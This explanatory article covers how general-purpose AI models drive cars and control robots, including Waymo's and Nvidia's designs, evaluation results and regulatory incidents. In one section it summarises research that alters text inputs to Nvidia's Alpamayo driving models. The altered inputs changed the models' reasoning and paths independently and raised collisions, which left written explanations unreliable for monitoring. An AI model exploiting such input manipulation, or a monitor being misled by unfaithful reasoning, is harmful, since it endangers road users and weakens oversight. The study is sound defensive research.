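# Self-driving cars, drones, robots and smart infrastructure run by general-purpose AI: capabilities and safety assurance

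## What are autonomous systems, and what does general AI add to them?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world without a person directing each action. Examples include self-driving cars, drones that carry parcels or inspect power lines, robots that move goods in warehouses, and control systems that time traffic signals, balance electricity grids or heat large buildings. For decades engineers built each system for one job, first with hand-written rules and later with neural networks trained only on data about that job. Developers have recently begun adding general-purpose models to these systems. These models learn from broad collections of text, images and video and can perform many tasks.

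SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated cars, lists "autonomous" among the terms to avoid, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside help. Many vehicles do rely on it. For example, remote staff at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, helped its cars about 4 times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Still, "autonomous" is the usual word for cars, drones and robots, and it does little harm as long as readers understand that people may be involved even when no one directs each action.

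### From sensing to acting

Suppose a car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h and a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead.

The car's cameras record the scene on all sides. Many cars also carry lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surfaces and returns a cloud of points. Other sensors report the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turn. Software then has to work out from these signals that, for example, a van 40 metres ahead is stationary, with its hazard lights flashing and its rear door open. These details help determine whether the car should wait behind the van, because a van at the back of a queue will move off when the light changes, while one whose driver is carrying boxes into a shop may stay for ten minutes.

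The car then predicts what the people around it will do. An oncoming cyclist will probably keep coming, and the courier may step out from behind the van. The car's own actions also affect what happens, since a driver following close behind will react if it brakes hard. Next, the car plans by choosing among the moves still available. It might slow down, let the cyclist through and then cross the centre line, leaving a wide gap beside the open door. Finally, a controller turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

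The car has to repeat this cycle many times a second. At 50 km/h it covers almost 14 metres every second, so if the software takes half a second to respond, the car travels about 7 metres on old information. A mistake early in the cycle carries through to the end. If the software mistakes the van for queueing traffic, the car will sit behind it indefinitely, however good its planning and steering are. Drones and robots run the same cycle with other sensors and motors. A building's heating controller runs it too, but can take minutes to respond.

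### Who is driving, and where

SAE International sorts road vehicles by which parts of this cycle the machine performs and which a person performs. Its levels cover steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or the time of travel.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Operating domain |
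|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
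| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

For the person in the car, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, that person is still the driver, even if the car is steering itself and holding its speed, because there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. The system must bring the car to a fallback state, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and summoning help. A Level 4 car can therefore run empty or with only passengers aboard, as robotaxis do.

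The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A level does not measure quality or safety, though people often read it as a grade of quality. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver on board, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over.

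A level also means little without the operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds a system is designed for. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can get onto the track. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a harder task. Only Level 5 has no such limits. A Level 5 car must cope wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, though it may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm and wait for it to pass.

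An operator can set the boundary of a domain without being able to list every situation the machine will meet inside it. For example, it can restrict its cars to dry city streets below a certain speed, but it cannot list every way a van might block one of those streets. A setting whose possible situations nobody can list in advance is called an open environment. Its long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together common.

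### Three ways to build the software

The traditional design gives each stage of the cycle its own module, and engineers specify by hand what one module passes to the next. They can test the modules separately and find out which one failed. But information is lost between modules. If the perception module reports only "vehicle, stationary", the planning module receives nothing about the open door or the courier unless somebody added them to the format. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that errors grow as they pass from one module to the next, and that hand-written rules often fail in complex or rare situations.

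In an end-to-end design, a single network turns sensor data into a planned path or direct control commands. Developers train it by imitation, using records of expert driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a score. Engineers don't have to specify in advance that open doors matter, because the network can learn this from examples. However, they find it hard to explain why the network acted as it did. Hu and colleagues also judge such networks fragile in situations that their training data barely cover, which is a problem for machines meant to work in open environments.

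Hybrids combine a learned model with separate planning software. In the version Hu and colleagues call a dual system, a large model interprets the scene slowly and passes guidance, as words or numbers, to a faster planner that works out the path and enforces physical and safety constraints. The work is divided largely because a model that has to reason at length and steer at once may do neither quickly enough. This division also creates a new interface, and the large model's conclusions about the courier help only if they reach the planner in time and in a form it can use.

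None of these designs requires a general-purpose model. A developer can train an end-to-end network on driving data alone, or put a general-purpose model inside one module of an otherwise traditional system. So if a new car outperforms the last one, the cause may be the architecture, more driving data or the broad training, and it takes a careful comparison to tell which.

### What the general-purpose models do

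A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model trained on broad data. Developers can adapt it to many tasks. Three kinds matter for machines that move.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given the street scene and a question, its output might be that the van is unloading and the driver will probably return to the rear door.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text, often with the machine's own speed and position, and puts out movements or a planned path. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

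a_t = H(F(x | θ))

where x is everything the model receives at time t, F is a VLM with learned parameters θ, and H is an added component, the action head, that converts the VLM's internal representation into an action a_t. The action can take several forms. Often it is a list of points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each a position that the car should reach at a set moment. It can also be a speed and a curvature over the next few seconds, or steering, throttle and brake values directly. Some models write the action out as text, which other software then has to translate into motion. Waymo and the chip maker Nvidia have both built driving models around VLMs.

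A world model takes in the current scene and a possible action by the machine, and predicts how the scene will change. The prediction can be a video, a map of occupied space or an internal representation. For the car behind the van, a world model could compare pulling out now with waiting three seconds, and predict that pulling out now would force the cyclist to brake. Developers use world models inside the machine to choose between plans, and outside it to generate scenes for training and testing.

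The case for putting such models into machines rests on the hypothesis that knowledge learned from broad data helps a machine handle situations missing from its own training data. For example, a car maker's driving records may include thousands of stopped vans but none with two people lowering a sofa onto the roof from an upstairs window. Text and pictures from the internet cover sofas, ropes and falling objects in general. If that knowledge carries over to driving, the car will keep clear of the van. Hu and colleagues use much the same reasoning to present VLAs as the more generalisable approach.

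The reasoning is plausible, but a good description of the sofa isn't enough to confirm it. The model also has to draw the right conclusion and turn it into a suitable path before the car reaches the sofa. A VLA can describe a scene sensibly and still plan a path that ignores the description, because it learned to describe mostly from internet data and to steer from driving data. Testing the reasoning therefore requires observing how the machine acts in situations absent from its driving data, ideally in comparison with a similar machine without the broad training.

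General AI means AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, and researchers dispute how closely today's general-purpose models approach it. "General-purpose" describes how a model learned and how many uses it has, and such a model can still have large gaps in what it can do. A model that must answer within a fraction of a second on a car's own computer is also usually much smaller than the leading models in data centres, so an impressive result from one of those is weak evidence of what the car can do.

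### How many are in use

In November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week by its own count (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and operating in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to a news report with unnamed sources cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter and had passed 390 million in total by 31 October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Its stated footprint of 30 cities seems to include places where it is still testing, such as London. Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. For worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge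 in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives estimates of 19,100 and of more than 22,000, while *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026) gives the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The sources probably define a humanoid or a shipment differently. Over 60% of the robots counted by the firm Counterpoint went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). None of these robotaxi or humanoid totals measures how much of the work a general-purpose model does.

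### Why a capable system is not yet an assured one

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a courier hidden from view by the van. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. If the car slows from 50 to 25 km/h, the hazard remains but the risk falls. The car needs less distance to stop, and any collision involves a quarter of the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A hazard can also arise without a breakdown, for example when every sensor works as intended but the software misreads the van.

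Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers often present the result as a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. A car that has safely passed a hundred stopped vans has demonstrated a capability. Assuring its safety also requires estimating how often it will fail, in which conditions and with what consequences, and justifying those estimates for streets it has not yet driven.

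Waymo has run into this problem despite an impressive record. The company reports that, over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. According to Sataua, three of them had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

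Both sets of facts can be true because closed freeway lanes make up such a tiny share of the 270 million miles that a car's handling them badly barely changes the average. The restriction will stay until Waymo can show regulators that its vehicles safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

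## How do general-purpose models drive cars?

The Waymo cars that California barred from its freeways run software derived from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo keeps that model private, so outsiders know it mainly through the company's own posts. Waymo has the track record on the road, but most of the independent testing has been done on Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo, because anyone can download it.

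### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's Foundation Model as two encoders and a decoder. The sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar signals over time. It outputs a list of objects with their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode what the network has learned to extract from a scene. The second encoder, a driving vision-language model (VLM), uses camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and tuned it on its own driving data. Both encoders feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates paths for the car.

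The embeddings may carry details missing from the explicit list of objects and lanes, such as a van's open rear door. Waymo also trains the parts together, so an error in the final path can change what the encoder learns to extract. The list is useful because it gives a separate onboard check definite objects and lanes to test each path against.

Waymo illustrates what the VLM adds with the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so the sensor-fusion encoder would correctly report free space that the car could drive through. The VLM can draw on what Gemini learned about fires in general and send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site.

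According to Waymo, VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive on their own. The VLM therefore supplies hints about what a scene means, and the fast encoder handles anything that needs an immediate response.

The full-sized model is too large to run in the car. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. The student that drives has the same overall structure as its teacher. Other students run Waymo's simulator and its automated critic of driving quality.

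The design is sensible, but the burning vehicle example isn't evidence of how well it works. Neither post gives figures for how often the VLM changes the car's plan, how often it does so wrongly, or how much of the teacher's grasp of rare scenes survives distillation. A coned-off freeway lane is similar to the fire in that the car may have room to drive but a good reason not to. Waymo's cars entered a closure of that kind in November. It is unclear from the incident which component failed, but it shows that having a VLM in the system doesn't guarantee that the car will act on what a scene means.

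### How Alpamayo-R1 gets from images to a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that is, in Hu and colleagues' terms, an end-to-end VLA. It takes in camera images and the car's own motion over the previous two seconds. In the main experiments it had only two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto.

The model first writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. In one example from the paper, the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". The model produces a path only after writing the explanation, so the path can depend on the explanation as well as on the images.

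The path covers a little over six seconds in 64 steps of a tenth of a second. Nvidia's team first tried predicting positions directly and found that sensor noise disrupted the training. They switched to predicting two numbers for each step, the acceleration a and the curvature κ (how sharply the car is turning). The speed v and heading θ then follow from the laws of motion:

v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i Δt

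θ_{i+1} = θ_i + κ_i (v_i Δt + ½ a_i Δt²)

where Δt is 0.1 seconds. The bracket is simply the distance covered in that step, so the car's heading changes by curvature times distance. This representation rules out some impossible paths from the start. For example, a car cannot slide sideways into the next lane, and no choice of a and κ will make it do so.

A component called a flow-matching decoder chooses the numbers. It starts from random values and shifts the whole sequence, in a few small steps, towards a plausible drive. To train it, the researchers take a recorded control sequence a and some random noise ε, and mix them:

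a_t = t a + (1 − t) ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded drive). The network takes the mixture, the scene and the written reasoning as input, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. Different random starts can produce different paths, which is useful when there is more than one good option. For example, a car behind a stopped van could wait or pull out to the left, but the average of those two paths might clip the van.

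The decoder is also fast. With five steps, it takes about 9 milliseconds to produce a path, compared with 222 for generating the path piece by piece, as a language model writes text. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, just within the roughly 100 that Nvidia's team regards as real time. Writing out the reasoning takes 70 of those milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about one metre. A version that plans without writing anything takes only 29 milliseconds in total. Nvidia measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful graphics processor, so a cheaper onboard computer might well take longer.

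### Teaching a model to explain and to steer

Nvidia trained the model in three stages, starting from a vision-language model. In the first stage, it learned to produce paths by imitating recorded driving. Nvidia's data, including the test data, totaled 80,000 hours from 25 countries.

The second stage added the reasoning, using 700,000 video clips with written explanations. Earlier collections of this kind were full of vague remarks such as "be cautious", or explained a manoeuvre by something that happened after it. To avoid this, the team had labellers find the moment about half a second before the driver reacted and name causes only from the two seconds before that moment. The labellers then picked the driver's decision, such as yielding or changing lane, from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking the cause to the decision. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and large AI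 models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

Labellers inferred these explanations without asking the drivers why they braked, so they can pick a plausible cause that had nothing to do with the braking. The model therefore learns to explain a manoeuvre as a reasonable observer would, and its explanations of its own manoeuvres may differ from what actually caused them.

The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers for each scene, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5. A simple rule checked whether the path did what the reasoning described. A third set of scores covered the path itself, including collisions and jerky movement. The researchers added these rewards one at a time:

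| Rewards | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Reasoning matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the team rewarded only the reasoning, the reasoning's grade rose by almost half, but the model's path matched it less often than before. The consistency reward repaired the match, but close encounters fell sharply only once the researchers penalised unsafe paths directly. Judging the four versions by how sensible their explanations sounded would therefore have missed the biggest difference in safety between them.

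### What the reasoning gained

Nvidia's team tested whether writing out the reasoning helps by comparing Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips to produce only paths. This is a good test of that question, but it doesn't measure the value of broad pretraining because both versions started from the same base model.

On difficult recorded scenes, the reasoning model's error over six seconds was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for the baseline. This is the "up to 12%" improvement in the paper's abstract. On more ordinary scenes, the improvement was just under 5%. The measure is generous because each model proposes six paths and is scored only on the one closest to the human driver's.

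The team also ran closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it perceives next. The simulation covered 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the baseline, a reported reduction of 35%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a reported reduction of 25%. But one percentage point of 75 scenes is less than one scene, and the stated margins are plus or minus 3 points for the baseline and 2 for Alpamayo-R1. The distance between events for which the car was at fault barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km. Other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test could not show how they would have responded to it.

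The off-road result is fairly persuasive, but the close-encounter result is not. Nvidia also put the model in a test car, which drove on city streets without a human taking over. This shows that the system can run in a real vehicle, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

Nvidia has since scaled the design up. Nvidia says the version released in August 2026 has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), whereas the 2025 comparisons with the baseline mostly used versions with half a billion. *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), the new version's model card, lists planning paths, labelling data and answering questions about images among its uses. Nvidia also offers Alpamayo as a teacher from which car makers can distil smaller onboard models, much as Waymo does in-house.

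### Can anyone check a car by reading its reasoning?

Nvidia says that written reasoning improves the car's paths and lets developers inspect and validate its decisions. The second benefit would answer the usual complaint that end-to-end networks are hard to inspect, but only if the text is reliably connected to how the car drives.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested the connection in two earlier members of the family, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the camera images fixed, added small errors to the text that the model receives with them, and compared the results with its output on clean text. They made up to 100 attempts on each of 195 recorded scenes and counted a success if any attempt worked, so the rates are upper bounds. The reasoning changed substantially in 84% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 42% for Alpamayo 1.5, and the path error grew by more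 than a metre in 34% and 12% respectively.

They then ran 50 closed-loop simulations without searching, using one random alteration to the text each time the model planned. Alpamayo 1 drifted well off its normal course for a sustained period in 72% of them, and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. Most of that drift did not end in a crash, but for Alpamayo 1 the altered text led to about three or four additional collisions.

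The reasoning and the path changed largely independently, which is more troubling for anyone hoping to monitor a car through its explanations. Often the explanation changed and the path hardly did, or the path went wrong while the explanation stayed much the same. The collision rate fell by about one percentage point in the recorded scenes where Alpamayo 1's reasoning changed, but rose by almost six points where its path changed. A supervisor reading the explanations would have raised alarms over harmless changes and missed some of the dangerous ones.

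A simple rule-based filter that tidies the text before it reaches the model can partly fix this weakness. It cut the rate of changed reasoning in Alpamayo 1 from 84% to 43%, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues point out that it would not stop someone who adapted to the filter or tampered with the images. The problem also depends on the car accepting text that varies. A developer could keep the main prompt constant, but navigation commands have to vary, and errors in them affected Alpamayo 1.5 in much the same way.

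However, in at least one model, the content of the written reasoning makes a large difference to what the car does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GRAVA*, argue that driving models reason badly because their text isn't tied to the scene. For each object that matters to the decision, their model marks a region of the image and gives a physical state, such as distance or speed. It then explains how each object constrains the car and writes the action as a direct continuation of that text. The researchers kept the scene the same and changed only the reasoning, from text that had led to a poor path to text that had led to a good one. The resulting path's score rose from 0.438 to 0.823 out of 1.

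The two results are compatible because the models and the tests differed. GRAVA trains reasoning and action as one sequence, while Alpamayo hands over to a separate decoder that also uses the images directly. Teymoorianfard and colleagues altered the input, which can affect the path without passing through the explanation, while Liu and colleagues altered the explanation itself. However, Liu and colleagues' reasoning text includes the driving decision, so the swap partly shows that a model told to stop will plan a stop. An inspector would need the text to list everything that influenced the path, and the swap doesn't establish that it does.

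GRAVA makes a good case that grounding improves driving. On the team's own set of rare and difficult scenes, the full model scored 90.1 out of 100, against 74.8 for a version that produced only actions. The team reports this as a 20.5% improvement, along with a 19.3% rise in compliance with constraints set by key objects. A version with coarser reasoning scored 77.9, so most of the gain came from grounding the text and spelling out what each object meant for the car. But before reinforcement learning on driving outcomes, the full model scored 73.1, slightly below the action-only version, which had received that training. As with Alpamayo-R1, the reasoning helped when the training also scored the driving. The gap is narrower on NAVSIM, a public test, where GRAVA scored 90.5 and the best model without language in the team's comparison, which used lidar as well as cameras, scored 88.1.

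### Following instructions

Developers also hope that passengers will be able to tell these cars what to do, but a model can appear to follow an instruction when it would have done the same thing anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of runs that start from an identical scene and differ only in the instruction, such as "turn left" and "go straight". The researchers confirmed that both manoeuvres are safe and possible by having a controller with privileged information complete each one. A model passes the pair only if it completes both manoeuvres as instructed.

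The models rarely carried out both instructions in a pair. In the CARLA driving simulator, six models each attempted 64 pairs in three different wordings. In 93.2% of the runs where a model carried out its instruction, it failed to carry out the other instruction in the pair. In a second set of 30 pairs, built from recordings of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it completed none of the pairs. In one scene, it kept its lane when told to keep its lane but failed to change lanes when told to change. Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model, also completed none.

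Some of the failures may come from running models in simulators and with input formats they were not trained on. That explanation is less convincing for Alpamayo 1.5 on the real-road scenes, where it clearly could drive. Ignoring a passenger isn't always dangerous, since a robotaxi should ignore some requests and can get its route from ordinary navigation software. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1 largely disregarded clearly written harmful instructions. Given the Language2Drive results, that looks more like a general insensitivity to instructions than good judgement. This matters if an operator wants to use instructions as a safety control, such as telling a car to keep out of a closed lane. In a small additional test, You and colleagues gave the models requests that conflicted with safety or could not be carried out. Where the right response was a safe alternative, the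 models failed all 24 trials.

### Cameras, lidar and the "false summit"

Waymo and Tesla disagree about which sensors a car needs and how to reach full autonomy. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that the company means to keep improving until the car no longer needs a driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the system relies on cameras alone and that Tesla trains it on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) places Tesla with Wayve and Waabi among the companies building end-to-end networks.

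The best argument for Tesla's approach is that its cars will meet more rare situations than Waymo's. Tesla's customers have far more cars than Waymo, and they drive in towns that no robotaxi company has mapped. Every time a driver takes over, Tesla gets a possible example of a mistake. Cameras are cheap enough to put in all of those cars. Human drivers manage without lidar, which suggests that images contain most of the information driving requires, and better AI should extract more from the same images. Waymo has moved partway towards Tesla's approach. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, so that data rather than engineers' assumptions determine what is relevant, and it used to rely heavily on data from human driving.

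Waymo argues that a more intelligent model cannot make up for information its sensors miss. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios. Radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view, and lidar measures distances that a camera-based system has to infer. A better model would infer distances more accurately, but it could not use camera images to detect a pedestrian completely hidden by glare. Waymo also uses detailed maps as a kind of memory, which help when visibility is poor and let the computer focus its processing on whatever has changed.

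Waymo describes developing a driver-assistance system into a driverless one as a "false summit", a lower point that climbers mistake for the peak. With a person at the wheel, the system never has sole responsibility, and the person may smooth over situations without noticing. If the car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the recording can't show whether the car would have corrected itself half a second later. An attentive driver may also prevent a difficult situation by slowing down early, which leaves nothing to record. Waymo says neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace what a company learns from cars with nobody at the wheel.

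This argument is strong as a claim about evidence, because supervised miles measure how a car and a driver perform together, and no number of them directly gives the failure rate of the car alone. It is weaker as a claim about learning. Supervised driving can still teach a system a great deal, and every driverless car, including Waymo's, has to make a first trip without any driverless experience. A company could start with driver assistance and then go through the closed-course tests and cautious driverless operation that Waymo recommends. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with a long head start, such as Waymo.

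The dispute combines choices that a developer could make separately. A car with lidar could run on one end-to-end network, and a camera-only car could have an independent check on its paths. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. He also said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This sensor comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the sensors, because the company, and presumably the roads, stayed the same. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post includes the numbers.

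## How do general-purpose models control robots, and can they recognise danger?

A household or factory robot has dozens of joints and has to handle objects, possibly next to a child, whereas a self-driving car controls little more than its speed and steering and has to avoid touching anything. The robot's model therefore has to produce much more complicated movements than a car's path, such as holding a cup firmly enough or opening a lid the right way. It also has to recognise dangers unrelated to collisions.

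### From a request to a motor command

Google DeepMind splits robot control between two models, much like the dual systems in some cars. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the pair, released in July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2, an embodied-reasoning VLM, talks to people, observes the room and works out the steps of a task. Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA, then turns each step into motor commands.

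One of Parada's examples is a request to Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". A reasoning model could split the request into walking to the table, picking up the can, walking to the shelves and lowering the can into the bin. It would send the first step as a short instruction to the VLA, which uses the instruction and camera images to move the robot's joints. Meanwhile, the reasoning model tracks progress and sends the next step once the last one is finished. If the can slips out of the robot's hand, the reasoning model should detect this and instruct the VLA to try again, so that the robot doesn't walk to the shelves empty-handed.

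Running a large network for every small joint adjustment would take too long, so a VLA usually predicts a short sequence of commands at once, called an action chunk. In the first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, a large network in a data centre interpreted the scene and a small decoder on the robot produced the chunks. According to the model's technical report, producing a chunk from a camera image took about a quarter of a second, but each chunk held enough commands for the robot to receive 50 a second. The robot could therefore move smoothly while acting on a slightly old view. If someone reached across the table at one metre per second, their hand would travel about 25 centimetres before a new image could affect the robot's movement.

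Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, builds its robot models in a similar way. Its first, π0 (2024), joins a VLM to a smaller network that generates action chunks by flow matching, the method Alpamayo-R1 uses for a car's path. In π0.5 (2025), a single model first writes the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movement. Using a single model avoids losing information in messages between a reasoning model and a movement model, but keeping them separate lets a developer upgrade the reasoning without retraining the part that moves the arms, and test whether the reasoning model refuses to pass on a dangerous step.

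### Carrying skills from one body to another

There is far less recorded robot movement than text on the internet, and movements recorded on one robot don't directly fit another with different arms, hands or cameras. Developers would like robots to learn from each other's data. Google DeepMind (2025) reported progress with Gemini Robotics 1.5, released that September. The model could transfer motions between robots without being specialised for each one, including for tasks that its training data had shown only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot.

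Gemini Robotics 2 extended control from the upper body to the whole humanoid, so that Apollo 2 could walk and crouch as well as handle objects on a table. It could also tie knots with a hand that moves in 22 independent ways. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Such quick adaptation is impressive if the robots then work well, but Parada gives no success rates for them. Parada also acknowledges that the humanoids still need to move faster.

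Version 2.5 of the VLA followed in November 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the type of task, and a 20% to 30% gain in speed. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. All three gains are larger than the range for whole types of task, so they are probably among the best examples. The robot still failed at almost half of its attempts to sweep up, which is hard to reconcile with the "human-level dexterity" advertised on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

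### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind also reported a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 did kitting, which meant picking metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placing them in the right containers. The reasoning model tracked the workflow while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The reported success rate was 96%.

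That sounds close to finished, but small failure rates add up quickly in repetitive work. If each task succeeds with probability 0.96 and failures are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

or about 44%. Over 500 tasks, the robot would fail about 20 times.

The calculation also treats 96% as exact, but Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the figure is based on. If the robot had succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%, and the chance of 20 successes in a row from about 6% to 80%. With 480 successes in 500 attempts, the range for 20 in a row would narrow to roughly 28% to 59%. The company also did not disclose how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line, and it is unclear whether a success means one bracket or a full container.

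The failures are probably not independent either. Glare from a window or a batch of tangled brackets would make several failures in a row more likely. The chance of a clean run of 20 would then be higher than 44%, but so would the chance of a bad spell in which somebody had to step in repeatedly. How much a failure matters depends on what happens next. A robot that drops a bracket and picks up another loses a few seconds, but a wrong bracket that nobody notices could end up in a car.

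None of this measures safety. Dropping a bracket usually harms nobody, and a robot could fill every container correctly while swinging its arm through a space where a worker is about to stand.

### Language models at the controls

A robot doesn't necessarily need a VLA. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that general language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Part of that finding no longer holds for newer models, which usually work as coding agents. The model looks at the camera images, writes a short program to move the robot, runs it and looks again. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, the company's general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. By the fifth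 iteration, the model had produced a remarkably good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. In November 2026, language models ranked first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, had odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0 on the same test, though these odds don't measure how much higher it would score. On the hardest tasks of a test with real robots, the best language model completed one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. Playground calculates that it would complete about nine in ten within a year if the pace of improvement since September continued, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

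Some of the benefit of broad training probably carries over to physical work, since language models that are better at coding also tend to be better at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates far higher at robot control than one would expect from its coding scores or general intelligence, and Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their general models specifically for robots. If so, part of the gain comes from robot training rather than broad training.

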